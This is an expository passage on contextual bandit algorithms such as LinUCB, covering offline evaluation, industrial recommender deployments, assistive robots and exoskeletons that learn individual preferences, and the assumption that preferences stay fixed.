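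Expiring articles are harder to deal with. *Improving offline evaluation of contextual bandit algorithms via bootstrapping techniques* (2014) points out that a news story stays active for a few hours to two days, and that its click rate falls throughout. With 20 articles, an algorithm in replay learns from one visit in twenty, but the stories age at their normal speed, so it has only a twentieth of the data from which to learn each story's appeal before the story disappears. A longer log doesn't help, because the extra visits involve different stories. The shortage of data penalises models with many weights to estimate, and it may explain why a method that resembled UCB and used no information about the reader won a public challenge scored by replay on Yahoo data.

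### The Yahoo experiment

Li and colleagues first tested LinUCB by replaying logged visits to Yahoo's front page from May 2009. For a random share of visits, the page showed an article picked at random from a pool that editors refreshed every hour. The researchers used 4.7 million visits from 1 May to tune each algorithm's exploration setting, and about 36 million from 3 to 9 May to compare the algorithms.

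The researchers began with nearly 1,200 features for each reader, covering gender, age, location and past activity on Yahoo's sites, and reduced them to six. Five measure how closely the reader resembles each of five groups of readers with similar tastes, and the sixth is always 1. Yahoo kept its click rates secret, so the results are given as multiples of the click rate from random choice.

In this design, the algorithm explores on a small share of the traffic and shows every other reader the article with the highest current estimated click rate. The table gives the click rates for those other readers. The last column shows the rates when each algorithm learned from only a random 1 per cent of the data.

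| Algorithm | Reader features | All data | 1% of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | no | 1.596 | 1.234 |
| UCB | no | 1.594 | 1.354 |
| Epsilon-greedy with a linear model | yes | 1.769 | 1.262 |
| LinUCB, disjoint | yes | 1.795 | 1.382 |
| LinUCB, hybrid | yes | 1.730 | 1.482 |

With all the data, disjoint LinUCB got 12.5 per cent more clicks than plain epsilon-greedy. Most of that gain came from using information about the reader. Epsilon-greedy with the same six features got 10.8 per cent more clicks than the plain version, and LinUCB's more careful exploration added only another 1.5 per cent. A policy given every article's average click rate in advance, but no information about the reader, would have scored only 1.615. Running a separate UCB in each of the five groups scored 1.781, so the features didn't need to be subtle.

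With 1 per cent of the data, the exploration rule mattered more. Adding features to epsilon-greedy gained only 2.3 per cent, while switching to UCB without features gained 9.7 per cent. The hybrid version of LinUCB, which shares some weights between articles, gained 20.1 per cent. This case resembles a *cold start*, when a recommender has little or no record of a new item or a new person. Sharing weights helped here, but with plenty of data it made the hybrid version slightly worse than the disjoint one.

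Li and colleagues also tried a warm start. They calculated an adjustment for each reader from September 2008 traffic and added it to the estimates of the algorithms without features. On the tuning day this did better than any policy that ignored the reader. But the results were less stable than those of algorithms that learned the weights as they ran, and UCB did not easily correct errors in the old adjustments.

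All of these figures come from replay, so their value depends on how well replay predicts live results. Li and colleagues checked this with three simpler models running on the live page, each with two to three million views a day. Editors sometimes forced an article onto the page, which shifted the live click rates, so they compared the models' ratios of replay to live clicks. If replay is equally accurate for two models, their ratios should be equal on any given day. The first comparison was between a model that showed the most popular article overall and one that showed the most popular article in the reader's age and gender group. Their ratios followed a line with a slope of 1.019 over 16 days. When the overall favourite was compared with a fully personalised model, the slope was 1.113 over 18 days. Li and colleagues call both results reliable, and replay seems good enough to rank models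 that differ widely. But a slope of 1.113 suggests an error of around 11 per cent in comparing the second pair, which is nearly as large as LinUCB's 12.5 per cent gain.

### Inverse-propensity weighting

Few companies want to serve random recommendations to millions of people. *Inverse-propensity weighting* can use a log from any policy that made random choices, as long as the probabilities are on record. The *propensity* $p_i$ is the probability with which the old policy chose the arm it showed in visit $i$. The estimated value of a new policy $\pi$ over $n$ visits is

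$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{p_i}\,r_i .$$

If the old policy showed one arm half as often as another, each logged showing of that arm counts twice as much. In the example with invented click rates for stories on pensions and a music player, the old policy might have favoured the music player story for all readers. The new policy would show that story only to teenagers and give older readers the pensions story.

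| Readers | Story | Propensity | Showings | Clicks | Clicks after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 teenagers | Music player | 0.9 | 900 | 72 | 72 / 0.9 = 80 |
| | Pensions | 0.1 | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| 1,000 older readers | Music player | 0.8 | 800 | 16 | 0 |
| | Pensions | 0.2 | 200 | 12 | 12 / 0.2 = 60 |

The weighted clicks add up to 140 for 2,000 readers, or 0.07 per visit, which is the new policy's true value. Replay would keep only the 1,100 visits on which the two policies agree. Those visits have 84 clicks, so replay would give an estimate of 0.076, which is too high because teenagers make up 82 per cent of those visits but only half the readers.

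Small propensities make the estimate unreliable. If the old policy had shown the pensions story to only 1 per cent of older readers, about ten of the thousand would have seen it, and each of their clicks would count as 100. The estimated click rate for older readers would be 0 in about 55 per cent of such logs and at least 0.10 in the others, though the true rate is 0.06. Many companies therefore cap the weights. A cap of 20 would make the estimate much steadier but lower its average from 0.06 to 0.012, so the new policy would look far worse than it is.

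An alternative is to fit a model that predicts the reward of every arm and use its predictions in place of the missing responses. Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*, using about 10,000 impressions from the Japanese fashion site ZOZOTOWN. The true click rate of the policy they evaluated was 0.00420. The prediction model gave a narrow 95 per cent interval, from 0.00438 to 0.00474, that excluded the true rate. Weighting gave intervals that included the true rate but were about 0.008 wide, nearly twice the rate. The researchers prefer a *doubly robust* estimator, which starts from the model's predictions and uses the weighted log to correct them. It is unbiased if either the model or the propensities are correct.

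No estimator can correct for an arm that had no chance of appearing. Plain LinUCB never chooses at random, so in each round every arm except the chosen one has a propensity of zero. A company that wants to test later policies on its log has to keep some randomness in its current policy.

### How a deployed recommender fits together

In most deployed systems, the bandit makes one decision in a longer chain. Spotify's Home page is a good example. Feijer, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits*, describe a bandit that decides how much of the page to give to podcasts and how much to music. An ordinary recommender has already scored the candidate shelves, which are rows of recommendations of one type. The bandit picks a target mix $p$ from a fixed list, using the listener's past behaviour, the device, the time of day and the day of the week.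 The program then builds a set of shelves $I$ that does well on

$$(1-\lambda)\,s(I)\;-\;\lambda\sum_c p(c)\log\frac{p(c)}{q(c)},$$

where $s(I)$ is the total relevance score, $q$ is the actual mix of content types $c$ on the page, and $\lambda$ sets how closely the page must match the target. If the target is 30 per cent podcasts, the sum is 0.154 for a page with 10 per cent and 0.006 for one with 25 per cent. The reward is 1 if the listener plays anything from the page. Because the arms are mixes and not songs, the bandit has few arms to learn about, even though the catalogue is enormous.

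Other companies narrow the choice by hand. *Designing for the Next Click* (Rath, Stiegler and colleagues, 2026) describes product pages at the American retailer Target, where staff selected 18 types of recommendation carousel and LinUCB ranks the best seven for each page. Some systems choose directly among many items. *Contextual User Browsing Bandits for Large-Scale Online Mobile Recommendation* (2020) reports a test on the Chinese shopping app Taobao in which the bandits picked 12 products from about 40,000. The researchers had to leave out one rival algorithm because the platform couldn't store a mean and a variance for every product.

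Each choice then goes into a log with its context, its response and, ideally, its propensity. Spotify's bandit explores on 1.5 per cent of occasions. If it spread those evenly over, say, ten mixes, each would have a propensity of 0.15 per cent and a weight of 667. Large weights like this are probably why Feijer and colleagues cap them when they evaluate new policies. They also found that exploring with mixes close to the listener's own history gave the model more successes to learn from than picking mixes uniformly, because a page far from someone's habits usually gets no plays. But the log then contains little evidence about listeners who would enjoy something quite different.

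A user's response may arrive too late to be useful. Uber's paper on its marketing messages, *Enhancing Personalized CRM*, explains that the company trains LinUCB in batches because user feedback is delayed. The delay is longer in *Impatient Bandits* (2025), which defines the reward for recommending a Spotify podcast as the listener's engagement with it over the next 60 days. Its algorithm updates its estimate of the reward from the engagement seen so far, whereas ordinary Thompson sampling would wait for the 60-day total.

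Many companies instead train on a quick substitute, such as a click on the day they send a message. Lee and colleagues, who work at the services marketplace Thumbtack, found that this can lead a bandit to favour worse messages. In a test of about five push messages, people who gave the same-day signal were more likely to become customers later. Yet the messages that produced the most same-day signals tended to convert worst, with a rank correlation of about −0.8 across messages. That is too few messages to establish the correlation firmly, but in a simulation of such a reversal, a policy that maximised the substitute did 50 per cent worse than random choice, even though the substitute and the final outcome had a correlation of 0.77 across people.

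Target refits its model every day on a moving window of recent data, and does part of the calculation in advance so that 95 per cent of requests take less than 25 milliseconds. In the Taobao test, each algorithm learned only from the visitors it had served. Otherwise, an algorithm that never explored could have benefited from data gathered by the others' exploration.

### Live tests in 2025 and 2026

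Spotify compared its bandit in an A/B test with a fixed rule that set each listener's mix from the previous 90 days of listening. The share of recommendations that led to a play rose by 36.6 per cent for podcasts and 3.9 per cent overall. Total listening time rose by 1.3 per cent, and the proportion of users who played something from the Home page rose by 1.5 per cent. Spotify has used the bandit since March 2025. Feijer and colleagues don't give the length of the test or the number of listeners, so the precision of these figures is unknown. They had earlier used logged data, with capped weights and slightly different measures, to estimate gains of 25.6 per cent for podcasts and 7.2 per cent overall, which were in the right direction but only roughly the right size.

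Unlike the 90-day rule, the bandit takes account of the time and the device, and it also uses a neural network with many more facts about the listener. So the test can't separate the value of knowing that someone plays podcasts on weekday mornings from the value of a better model.

Target's test ran for almost two weeks on 30 per cent of the traffic to product pages that people reach from outside the site, split evenly between LinUCB and a fixed order of carousels. Rath and colleagues report that all of these changes were statistically significant:

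| Change with LinUCB | Web | App |
|---|---|---|
| Click rate | +4.9% | +2.4% |
| Order conversion | +2.8% | +0.23% |
| Additions to cart per visitor | +1.5% | +1.10% |
| Share of visitors who bought | +2.2% | +0.2% |

The gains were larger on the web, where most visitors hadn't logged in and the system knew almost nothing about them. This suggests that LinUCB learned more about products, and about which carousels work well in general, than about individual tastes. Within a few days it was putting "Users also viewed" in the top place much more often, and best-selling new arrivals less often. A bandit without context might have achieved much of the same improvement, but Target didn't test one. Rath and colleagues also report that daily regret levelled off after three days. They estimated regret as the gap between the chosen carousel and the one that a second model, trained on earlier data,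 predicted to be best. A falling gap shows that the two models increasingly agreed, but both could still be wrong.

At Thumbtack, Lee and colleagues ran LinUCB on five push messages, with 10 per cent of users receiving a random one. The main business result was null. In one group of users, the trained policy beat random assignment by 43 per cent ($z = 3.11$), but they call this finding exploratory because looking at several groups makes a chance success more likely. They attribute the null result to the five messages working about equally well in the group that produced most of the conversions, which would leave any algorithm little to gain by choosing among them.

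The fantasy-sports company Dream11 ran one of the largest recent tests. According to *Hierarchical Contextual Uplift Bandits for Catalog Personalization* (2026), the test covered 6 million users in February and March 2025, and the company began extending the system to everyone that May. The reward gave revenue a weight of 1 and short-term engagement and long-term retention weights of 0.5 each, so the bandit learns what people will pay for at least as much as what they enjoy.

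*Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (2025) reviews A/B tests on news sites. In one test, on a large commercial app, increasing exploration and using a measure of each user's activity did not bring the expected gains in clicks or variety.

### When platforms prefer other methods

If one option is best for nearly everyone, a company can find it with an A/B test and stop experimenting. *Why We Use Separate Tech Stacks for Personalization and Experimentation*, by Zhao and Schultzberg of Spotify, gives the example of a "Buy Now" button. An A/B test finds the button that works best on average, while a contextual bandit continues to show different buttons to different people. They regard the bandit as a product feature that itself needs an A/B test against showing everyone the same button.

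Lee and colleagues recommend comparing three policies before adopting a contextual bandit: the best single message for everyone, a bandit without context, and a bandit with context. Comparing only with random choice makes personalisation look better than it is. They simulated five messages that differed slightly in quality, each of which worked equally well for every kind of user. The contextual policy still beat random choice by 11.6 per cent because it avoided the weaker messages, but it had no advantage over the best single message. That message was hard to identify, though, and in 31 per cent of simulations the one that did best in the earlier data wasn't the best in the later data. A contextual bandit can therefore be useful even when it has learned nothing about individual preferences, because it can protect against choosing the wrong message for everyone.

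Exploration also worsens results, mostly at the start, when the bandit has the least data. *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments* (2026) proposes using data from an ordinary A/B test to estimate in advance whether a bandit would do better. Such a test assigns people to options at random with known probabilities, so its logs are suitable for off-policy evaluation. Exploration is harder to avoid for new content. Kanase and Zhao (2022), in *An Application of Causal Bandit to Content Optimization*, used a contextual bandit at Amazon to introduce new rows of products on shopping pages, since there is no past data for ranking a row that nobody has seen.

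Target chose a bandit as a compromise between supervised ranking models, which learn from past data and can't try new orders, and full reinforcement learning, which can plan over a whole visit but needs more data and is harder to build. The choice of bandit also depends on what engineers can maintain. Feijer and colleagues used epsilon-greedy at Spotify, although they note that UCB has beaten it in many settings and plan to try it. *Contextual Bandits in Payment Processing* (Vangara and Egg, 2025) reports that bandits built on regression models brought benefits at the payments company Adyen but could make a policy's performance unstable over time. This instability matters because a payments company can lose more money on a few bad days than it gains from a slightly better average.

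## Robots and assistive devices that adapt to one person

An assistive robot often has to learn from a few dozen interactions with one person, whereas a recommender pools responses from millions of visitors. With so few interactions, worst-case regret bounds are too loose to be informative. Exploration is also riskier than in a recommender, because trying an unsuitable force on someone's stomach can hurt them, while showing them an unsuitable headline wastes a moment of their time.

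Giving feedback also takes more effort. People click in the course of reading, but to compare two ways of walking they have to try both. Akalin and Loutfi (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics*, report that people who train robots give less feedback over time, because of boredom or fatigue, and tend to give more reward than punishment. Silence late in a session may therefore mean that the person is tired, not that the robot is doing well.

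What the reward measures also matters. Some of these systems learn what a person finds comfortable, while others learn how to complete a task, and a robot can do well at one and badly at the other.

### Ranking points of contact

*PrioriTouch* (Madan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies a robot arm that washes a person in bed. To wipe the upper arm, the robot may have to reach across the torso and touch the person in several places at once. Easing the pressure on the stomach may increase it on the shoulder, so the robot has to learn which matters more to this person.

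The robot has one objective for following its washing path and one for each body part it touches. For body part $b$, the objective is to reduce the excess force

$$\max\big(0,\; f(b) - f_{\max}(b)\big),$$

where $f(b)$ is the measured force and $f_{\max}(b)$ is the most that the person finds comfortable. A controller carries out the objectives in strict order. The first can use any movement it needs, and each later one can use only movements that don't disturb those above it.

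Each bandit arm is a complete ranking of body parts. The simulated washing task involved seven parts, which can be ranked in 5,040 ways, so trying every ranking is impractical. The learner, LinUCB-Rank, fills the ranking from the top. It scores each body part for first place as LinUCB scores arms, and picks the highest. It then adds that choice to the context and scores the remaining parts for second place, and so on. The context has 15 numbers: the force on each body part, the robot arm's distance from its planned position, and the rank already given to each part.

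In the published pseudocode, the weights and the context depend only on the position in the ranking, so every remaining body part would get the same score. The working version presumably has separate weights for each body part.

The reward combines the person's comments with a penalty for excess force. The system converts a comment such as "my stomach hurts a bit" into a body part and one of four requests, here the stomach and a small decrease. A body part gets a positive reward if the person mentioned it, and otherwise a penalty that depends on how far off its rank is. The reward does not measure how clean the person gets. In a separate test with 11 people, 10 preferred to describe their discomfort rather than give a force in newtons, and they found it less demanding.

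LinUCB-Rank has to explore, but most of its exploration takes place in a simulation of the robot and the person:

1. The person complains, and the robot updates the comfort limit for that body part.
2. The robot moves its arm to a safe position.
3. The simulation starts from the situation that caused the complaint.
4. LinUCB-Rank tries different rankings in the simulation until it settles on one.
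5. The robot resumes washing with the new ranking.

The pause averaged 52 seconds and fell to about 30 seconds as the estimates improved. The person therefore teaches the robot mainly about their comfort limits, and the bandit uses simulation to find the ranking that stays within them.

The first limits come from other people. Madan and colleagues asked 98 adults, half of whom reported a disability, where on the body they would accept a robot's touch. They then set

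$$f_{\max}(b) = 0.7\, f_{\text{pain}}(b)\, S(b),$$

where $f_{\text{pain}}(b)$ is a published pain limit and $S(b)$ is the number of times people selected that body part, divided by the number for the most popular part. If the pain limit is 100 newtons and people selected the part half as often as the most popular one, the limit is 35 newtons. This assumes that willingness to be touched somewhere indicates how much force is comfortable there. It is a cautious starting point, but the two could easily differ.

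In the simulated washing task, with four paths and three simulated users, LinUCB-Rank exceeded the comfort limits significantly less often than a fixed ranking did. It also did better than a simple rule that gives priority to the body part with the largest excess force. Eight people without visible mobility limitations then compared it with that rule on a real robot, which wiped coffee grounds off their arms and legs. They rated both methods from 1 to 5:

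| | Simple rule | LinUCB-Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 2.53 | 3.06 |
| Safety | 4.59 | 4.65 |
| Comfort | 4.65 | 4.82 |

Seven of the eight preferred LinUCB-Rank. If the methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 7 per cent of the time. The largest gain was in task performance, although the bandit's reward was based on comfort. With the simple rule, comfort was already near the top of the scale, so the study could provide little evidence of whether the robot had learned individual preferences.

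### Picking up food and asking for help

In *To Ask or Not To Ask*, Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues (2024) used LinUCB in a robot that spears pieces of food for people who can't feed themselves. The reward is 1 if the robot picks up the piece and 0 if it fails, so the robot learns how to pick up food but not which foods the person likes.

The context is a list of 2,048 numbers that a neural network extracts from a photograph of the food. Six of the seven arms are ways of using the fork, each combining one of three tilts with one of two rotations. The seventh is to ask the person which of the six to use. Banerjee and colleagues assume that the person knows the best one, so asking helps the robot succeed, but it also adds to the person's workload.

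Banerjee and colleagues ran an online study to estimate that workload with 14 people with mobility limitations, three occupational therapists who simulated such limitations, and 89 people without them. Over about an hour and a half, participants answered questions from a simulated robot, sometimes while doing sums or transcribing a video. They rated how demanding and how rushed each question felt and how much effort it took. The average workload score was 0.40 for the people with real or simulated limitations and 0.36 for the rest. The researchers then fitted a linear model that predicts a person's workload from their initial workload and the questions they have recently answered. On held-out data, its squared error was more than a third lower than that of a constant prediction.

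The robot asks only if it is uncertain enough to justify the burden. Let $\hat r_1$ and $\hat r_2$ be the estimated chances of success for the best and second-best ways of using the fork, and let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be their uncertainty bonuses. The robot calculates

$$G = (\hat r_2 + u_2) - (\hat r_1 - u_1),$$

which is how much better the second could be if the estimates are wrong in the least favourable direction. It asks if $G$ exceeds the predicted workload multiplied by a constant. Suppose the estimates are 0.7 and 0.5, both bonuses are 0.2, and the threshold is 0.15. Then $G$ is 0.2 and the robot asks. Once the bonuses have shrunk to 0.05, $G$ is −0.1 and the robot acts alone. The rule can also trigger unnecessary questions. If two methods both have an estimate of 0.9 and a bonus of 0.1, $G$ is again 0.2, even though either would probably work.

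Nineteen people tested the robot with banana, carrot and cantaloupe, and it had up to three attempts at each piece. One participant had multiple sclerosis, and the others had no mobility limitations.

| Method | Average success per attempt | Pieces picked up, out of 3 | Questions per plate | Rise in workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinUCB, never asks | 0.38 | 2.00 | 0 | −0.02 |
| Asks when uncertain | 0.68 | 2.53 | 1.74 | 0.21 |
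| Always asks | 0.87 | 2.68 | 3 | 0.39 |

Asking only when needed gave most of the benefit of asking every time and added about half as much workload. In most trials the robot asked about the banana, which is soft and needs a tilted fork, and handled the other two foods without asking.

In the simulations, the robot's performance depended heavily on the workload model. When the model was based on data from people without mobility limitations, the robot asked about 87 per cent of foods and had an average success of 0.67. When it was based on data from people with limitations and the therapists, the robot asked about only 33 per cent and its success fell to 0.34, barely above the 0.29 it achieved without asking. A robot whose model predicts that questions burden disabled people more may therefore serve them worse. Yet the participant with multiple sclerosis reported low workload with all three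 methods, possibly because they often ask for help in daily life. One person's response can't show how others would respond, but it is risky to rely on a group average instead of finding out how much a particular person minds being asked.

### Comparing exoskeleton gaits

Comfort is harder to score than whether a robot has picked up food, so researchers who adjust exoskeletons often ask wearers to compare one setting with another. Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues did this with Atalante, an exoskeleton with 12 motorised joints, in *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* (2019). They also measured how much energy the wearers used, but could not infer preferences from it because the motors move the wearers' legs.

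The CoSpar algorithm is a dueling bandit that chooses from a library of gaits computed in advance to be stable. In the main experiment, the arms were 15 step lengths between 8 and 18 centimetres. CoSpar picks each gait by Thompson sampling. The wearer tries it, compares it with the previous gait and can suggest a longer or shorter step. CoSpar treats the suggestion as another comparison that the suggested gait won. Its model assumes that similar step lengths have similar utilities, so each comparison provides information about several gaits.

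Three able-bodied people each completed 20 trials. They then tried the gaits that CoSpar rated highest, average and lowest, without being told which was which, and ranked them. All three people's rankings matched CoSpar's, which would happen by chance one time in 216. This shows that CoSpar had learned the broad pattern of each person's preferences, but not that its top-rated gait was better than other good gaits.

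Adding more settings makes the search much harder. With six settings and ten values for each, there are a million possible gaits. In *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits*, Tucker, Cheng and colleagues (2020) considered only a small subset of the possible gaits at a time. In each trial, their algorithm draws a random line through the gait it currently estimates to be best, then chooses among the gaits on that line and those that already have feedback.

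Six able-bodied people each completed 30 trials, which took about an hour after an hour of preparation. The researchers then compared the gait the algorithm rated best for each person with four random gaits, without telling participants that the test had begun. Four people preferred the algorithm's choice every time, one preferred it three times, and one preferred it only once. That makes 20 out of 24, but random gaits are a weak baseline, and 30 trials evidently weren't enough for one person. None of the six had used an exoskeleton before, so some may still have been discovering what they liked, which Chan and colleagues study directly.

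A hip exoskeleton for people who can already walk took less time to adjust. *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences* (Ramella, Ijspeert and Bouri, 2025) used 12 comparisons per person, which took nine minutes in total. In each comparison, the wearer walked for 20 seconds with one pattern of assistance, five seconds with none and 20 seconds with another. The algorithm assumed that utility was a weighted sum of six features, such as the strength and timing of the push, so it had only six weights to learn.

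The eight healthy wearers ended up with different patterns, and they consistently preferred their own when they compared it with an altered one. But the alterations were large, changing the peak torques by 2 newton-metres within a permitted range of only 3. The test shows that people could recognise a substantially different pattern and liked it less, but not how close the algorithm came to the best one.

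None of these three algorithms has inputs for context, such as the slope of the ground or the wearer's tiredness, so each learns one preferred setting per person, which may not suit them on a hill.

### Social robots

*What you reward is what you learn* (2026) tested Thompson sampling on a robot that chose how to speak to people in a public place. The bandit used no context. For each way of speaking, it kept a probability distribution over the success rate, based on past successes and failures.

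The researchers compared three rewards: the user's rating on a questionnaire, whether the conversation came to a proper close, and whether it lasted at least two turns. A remote observer judged the last two. Only the rating measures what the user thought of the robot, since the other two are closer to measures of task success.

The researchers recorded context, including whether there was a crowd and why the person had approached, but used it only in a regression after the interactions. The robot could therefore learn which way of speaking worked best on average, but not whether people who want practical help prefer a different one from people who are curious. Leaving out context is a bigger problem here than with an exoskeleton, because a robot in a public place interacts with many different people.

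Context also makes teaching slower. In *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025), 12 people taught a robot how the situation affected their preferences about only two things, its distance from a person and its distance from a stove. The sessions took 70 to 90 minutes.

### Learning a clinician's style

*Human-in-the-Loop Multi-Agent Ventilator Decision Support with Contextual Bandit Preference Learning* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that recommends ventilator settings in intensive care. Language models assess the patient and propose settings, and fixed rules check them for safety. The clinician accepts the proposal or rejects it with a reason. After a rejection, the system tries again.

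The bandit learns the clinician's preferences, not the patient's. Its 12 arms are categories of preference, such as making small changes, moving boldly towards a target, putting lung protection first, or waiting when data are missing. When the clinician accepts a proposal, the system updates that clinician's profile, which affects how it ranks later proposals. The paper doesn't give the update formula, so it is hard to tell how much the bandit explores.

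Li and colleagues tested the system on past hospital records containing 7,447 ventilator settings. They measured how closely it predicted the next setting that clinicians had recorded, and experts rated its recommendations in 100 cases from 1 to 5. These are the results with GPT-5.2 as the language model:

| Version | Mean squared error | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 0.343 | 2.63 |
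| System without preferences | 0.128 | 3.89 |
| Full system | 0.102 | 4.11 |

Most of the improvement came from the rest of the system, and preferences added a smaller gain. The number of rejected proposals per case tended to fall over 100 cases, but that result comes from one clinician, and later cases may have been easier. Nobody used the system to treat a patient. Matching past settings shows only that the system can imitate clinicians, whose habits may not be best for the patient.

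### Reducing the number of trials

Getting more information from each trial can reduce the number of trials needed. In *Improving through Interaction* (2026), people ranked three robot movements at a time, including gestures meant to express happiness, sadness or anger. A ranking of three has six possible outcomes and can provide up to 2.6 bits of information, compared with at most one bit from a choice between two. The researchers stopped at three because human memory is limited. Even simple choices become tiring, and *CRED* (2026) asked its 25 participants for only six comparisons per task and limited the study to three methods to avoid fatigue.

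Designers can also remove bad options before learning starts. Ramella and colleagues kept the peak forces low so that every pattern would be comfortable, and Atalante's library contains only gaits that engineers have already computed. These limits reduce risk and the number of options, but they also prevent the algorithm from finding settings outside them that someone would have liked.

Other limits have to be learned. Li, Tucker and colleagues (2020), in *ROIAL*, asked exoskeleton wearers to put gaits into ordered categories, the lowest of which was for gaits that felt unsafe or uncomfortable. Their algorithm continues to consider a gait only if

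$$\hat f + \lambda \hat\sigma > b_1,$$

where $\hat f$ is its estimated utility, $\hat\sigma$ is the uncertainty of that estimate, and $b_1$ is the upper boundary of the lowest category. Suppose the boundary is 0 and a gait has an estimate of 0.2 and an uncertainty of 0.6. With $\lambda = 0.5$ the total is 0.5, so the gait remains an option. With $\lambda = -0.45$ it is −0.07, so the algorithm avoids the gait.

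A negative $\lambda$ reverses the effect of LinUCB's bonus. In simulations, the algorithm tried fewer bad gaits with $\lambda = -0.45$ than with unrestricted exploration, and it predicted preferences among the remaining gaits about as accurately. Li and colleagues accept an occasional uncomfortable gait because methods that rule out every mistake can be too cautious to learn much. Accepting a bad gait is reasonable if it only feels awkward, but not if it could cause a fall.

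A robot can also learn a task before it adapts to a person, so that the person's feedback doesn't have to teach it basic skills. In *Personalization in Human-Robot Interaction through Preference-based Action Representation Learning*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) left a pre-trained policy unchanged and trained an adjustment to its actions that fits the person's preferences while staying close to the original actions. In simulated care tasks and a study with eight people, this method personalised the robot better than existing methods and reduced its task performance less.

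Data about other people's preferences are harder to use well. The method in *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (2026) learns only from the wearer, because collecting preferences from many people is expensive. Such data can also mislead. *Coloring Between the Lines* (2025) surveyed 60 people online about how they would want a robot to feed them and found that their preferences varied substantially. Only 13 had ever been fed as an adult, so even an accurate average of their answers might not suit people who need the robot.

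The exoskeleton studies have the same problem, since all their participants could walk unaided. Tucker and colleagues expect people with paraplegia to have different preferences. Thousands of clicks can correct a news page's bad initial assumptions, but after 20 or 30 trials, the gait an exoskeleton's algorithm selects may still depend heavily on its designers' assumptions.

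## The assumption that preferences stay fixed, and tests of it

Nearly all the algorithms described so far rely on the stationary-preference assumption, which holds that the rule linking context and arm to expected reward does not change over time. Li and colleagues state it for LinUCB as

$$\mathbb{E}[r_{t,a}\mid x_{t,a}] = x_{t,a}^\top\theta_a^* \quad\text{for all } t.$$

The context and the reward have a subscript $t$ because they differ from round to round. The true weights $\theta_a^*$ have no $t$, so $\mu(a \mid x)$ is the same function in every round.

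Preferences can stay fixed while new readers arrive, editors replace articles, and the best arm differs from one visit to the next. *Finite-Time Analysis of Kernelised Contextual Bandits* (2013) studies this case, in which the contexts and the best arm change but the weights do not. Li and colleagues note that LinUCB remains valid even if the mix of contexts shifts, as it would if a site popular with teenagers began to attract pensioners.

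The assumption also allows for a person's mood to vary at random. *A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits* (2023) calls a bandit stationary if the distribution of rewards from a sequence of choices depends on the choices and not on when the algorithm makes them. Suppose a reader visits once a day and, independently each day, has a 50% chance of being in the mood for sport. They click on a sports story with probability 0.9 on days when they are in the mood and 0.1 on other days. The algorithm can't distinguish this reader from one who clicks with probability 0.5 every day, so the assumption holds. It fails if each mood tends to last several days, because yesterday's click is then better evidence about today than about next month.

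### What the assumption buys

LinUCB weights every round equally, so a click from three years ago counts as much as one from this morning. This is correct if preferences are fixed, because both clicks are then evidence about the same parameters.

More data also never makes LinUCB less certain. After the page shows an arm in context $z$, the squared width for that arm in any context $x$ falls by

$$\frac{(x^\top A_a^{-1} z)^2}{1+z^\top A_a^{-1} z},$$

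which can't be negative. Once the algorithm has good evidence that an arm is inferior, it can stop testing it, and the average regret per round can shrink towards zero. Min and Russo (2023), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning*, study environments that keep changing. There the algorithm can't resolve its uncertainty before the next change, so it has to keep exploring and keeps making mistakes.

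### Changes that the context can absorb

Some apparent changes in preference disappear when the context includes their cause. Suppose a reader clicks on news with probability 0.08 in the morning and 0.02 in the evening, and on music stories with probability 0.04 at any time. If half the visits are in the morning, an algorithm whose context omits the time of day estimates 0.05 for news, shows it all day and gets 0.05 clicks per visit. An algorithm whose context includes the time of day can show news in the morning and music in the evening, and get 0.06. The reader's habits are the same in both cases, but only the second algorithm can represent them with a fixed function. Min and Russo recommend treating predictable differences, such as those between day and night, as context.

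Including recent history in the context can account for some satiation in the same way. Suppose the probability of a click on a sports story is $0.8 - 0.1k$, where $k$ is the number of sports stories among the last five shown. The probability falls from 0.8 to 0.3 as the reader tires of sport, but the formula stays the same. *Constraint Sampling Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes earlier work by Warlop, Lazaric and Mary, in which a linear model based on how recently people had seen a type of film fitted their ratings well.

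If the context includes a reader's recent history, each choice affects later contexts, which the contextual-bandit model rules out. Regret compares each choice with the best arm in the context that actually occurred. An algorithm that shows a reader so many sports stories that they lose interest, then correctly picks the best of what remains, therefore has no regret. Minimizing regret doesn't require it to hold back sports stories to preserve the reader's interest.

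Other changes matter little because they affect all arms equally. On a public holiday, people may click less on everything, but the same story is still the best one to show. Min and Russo simulated two arms whose rewards shared a rapid fluctuation and also had slower fluctuations of their own. In one run of 1,000 rounds, the best arm changed only five times. They tested algorithms that allowed for change, and the regret depended on the separate fluctuations and hardly at all on the shared one.

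### An arm liked 100 times and then never again

If the context doesn't record the cause of a change, the old data become misleading. In the simplest case, the context has one feature that always equals 1. With a ridge penalty of 1, the estimate is then the total reward divided by one more than the number of showings. After a person has liked an arm 100 times in a row, the estimate is 100/101, or 0.99. If they never like it again, the estimate after $m$ further showings is

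$$\hat\theta = \frac{100}{101+m}.$$

The estimate is 0.5 after 99 rewards of zero and falls below 0.5 only after the hundredth. The delay grows with the history, so 1,000 likes would take 1,000 zeros to offset. If a greedy algorithm knew of another arm that this person likes half the time, it would lose about 50 rewards before switching to that arm.

The confidence interval fails for longer than the estimate does. These are the 95 per cent intervals that Li and colleagues' formula gives:

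| Rewards of zero since the change | Estimate | Interval | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.33 to 0.66 | 0 |
| 400 | 0.20 | 0.09 to 0.30 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 | 0 |

The interval excludes the true value until about 1,700 zeros have accumulated, and meanwhile it keeps narrowing around a wrong estimate.

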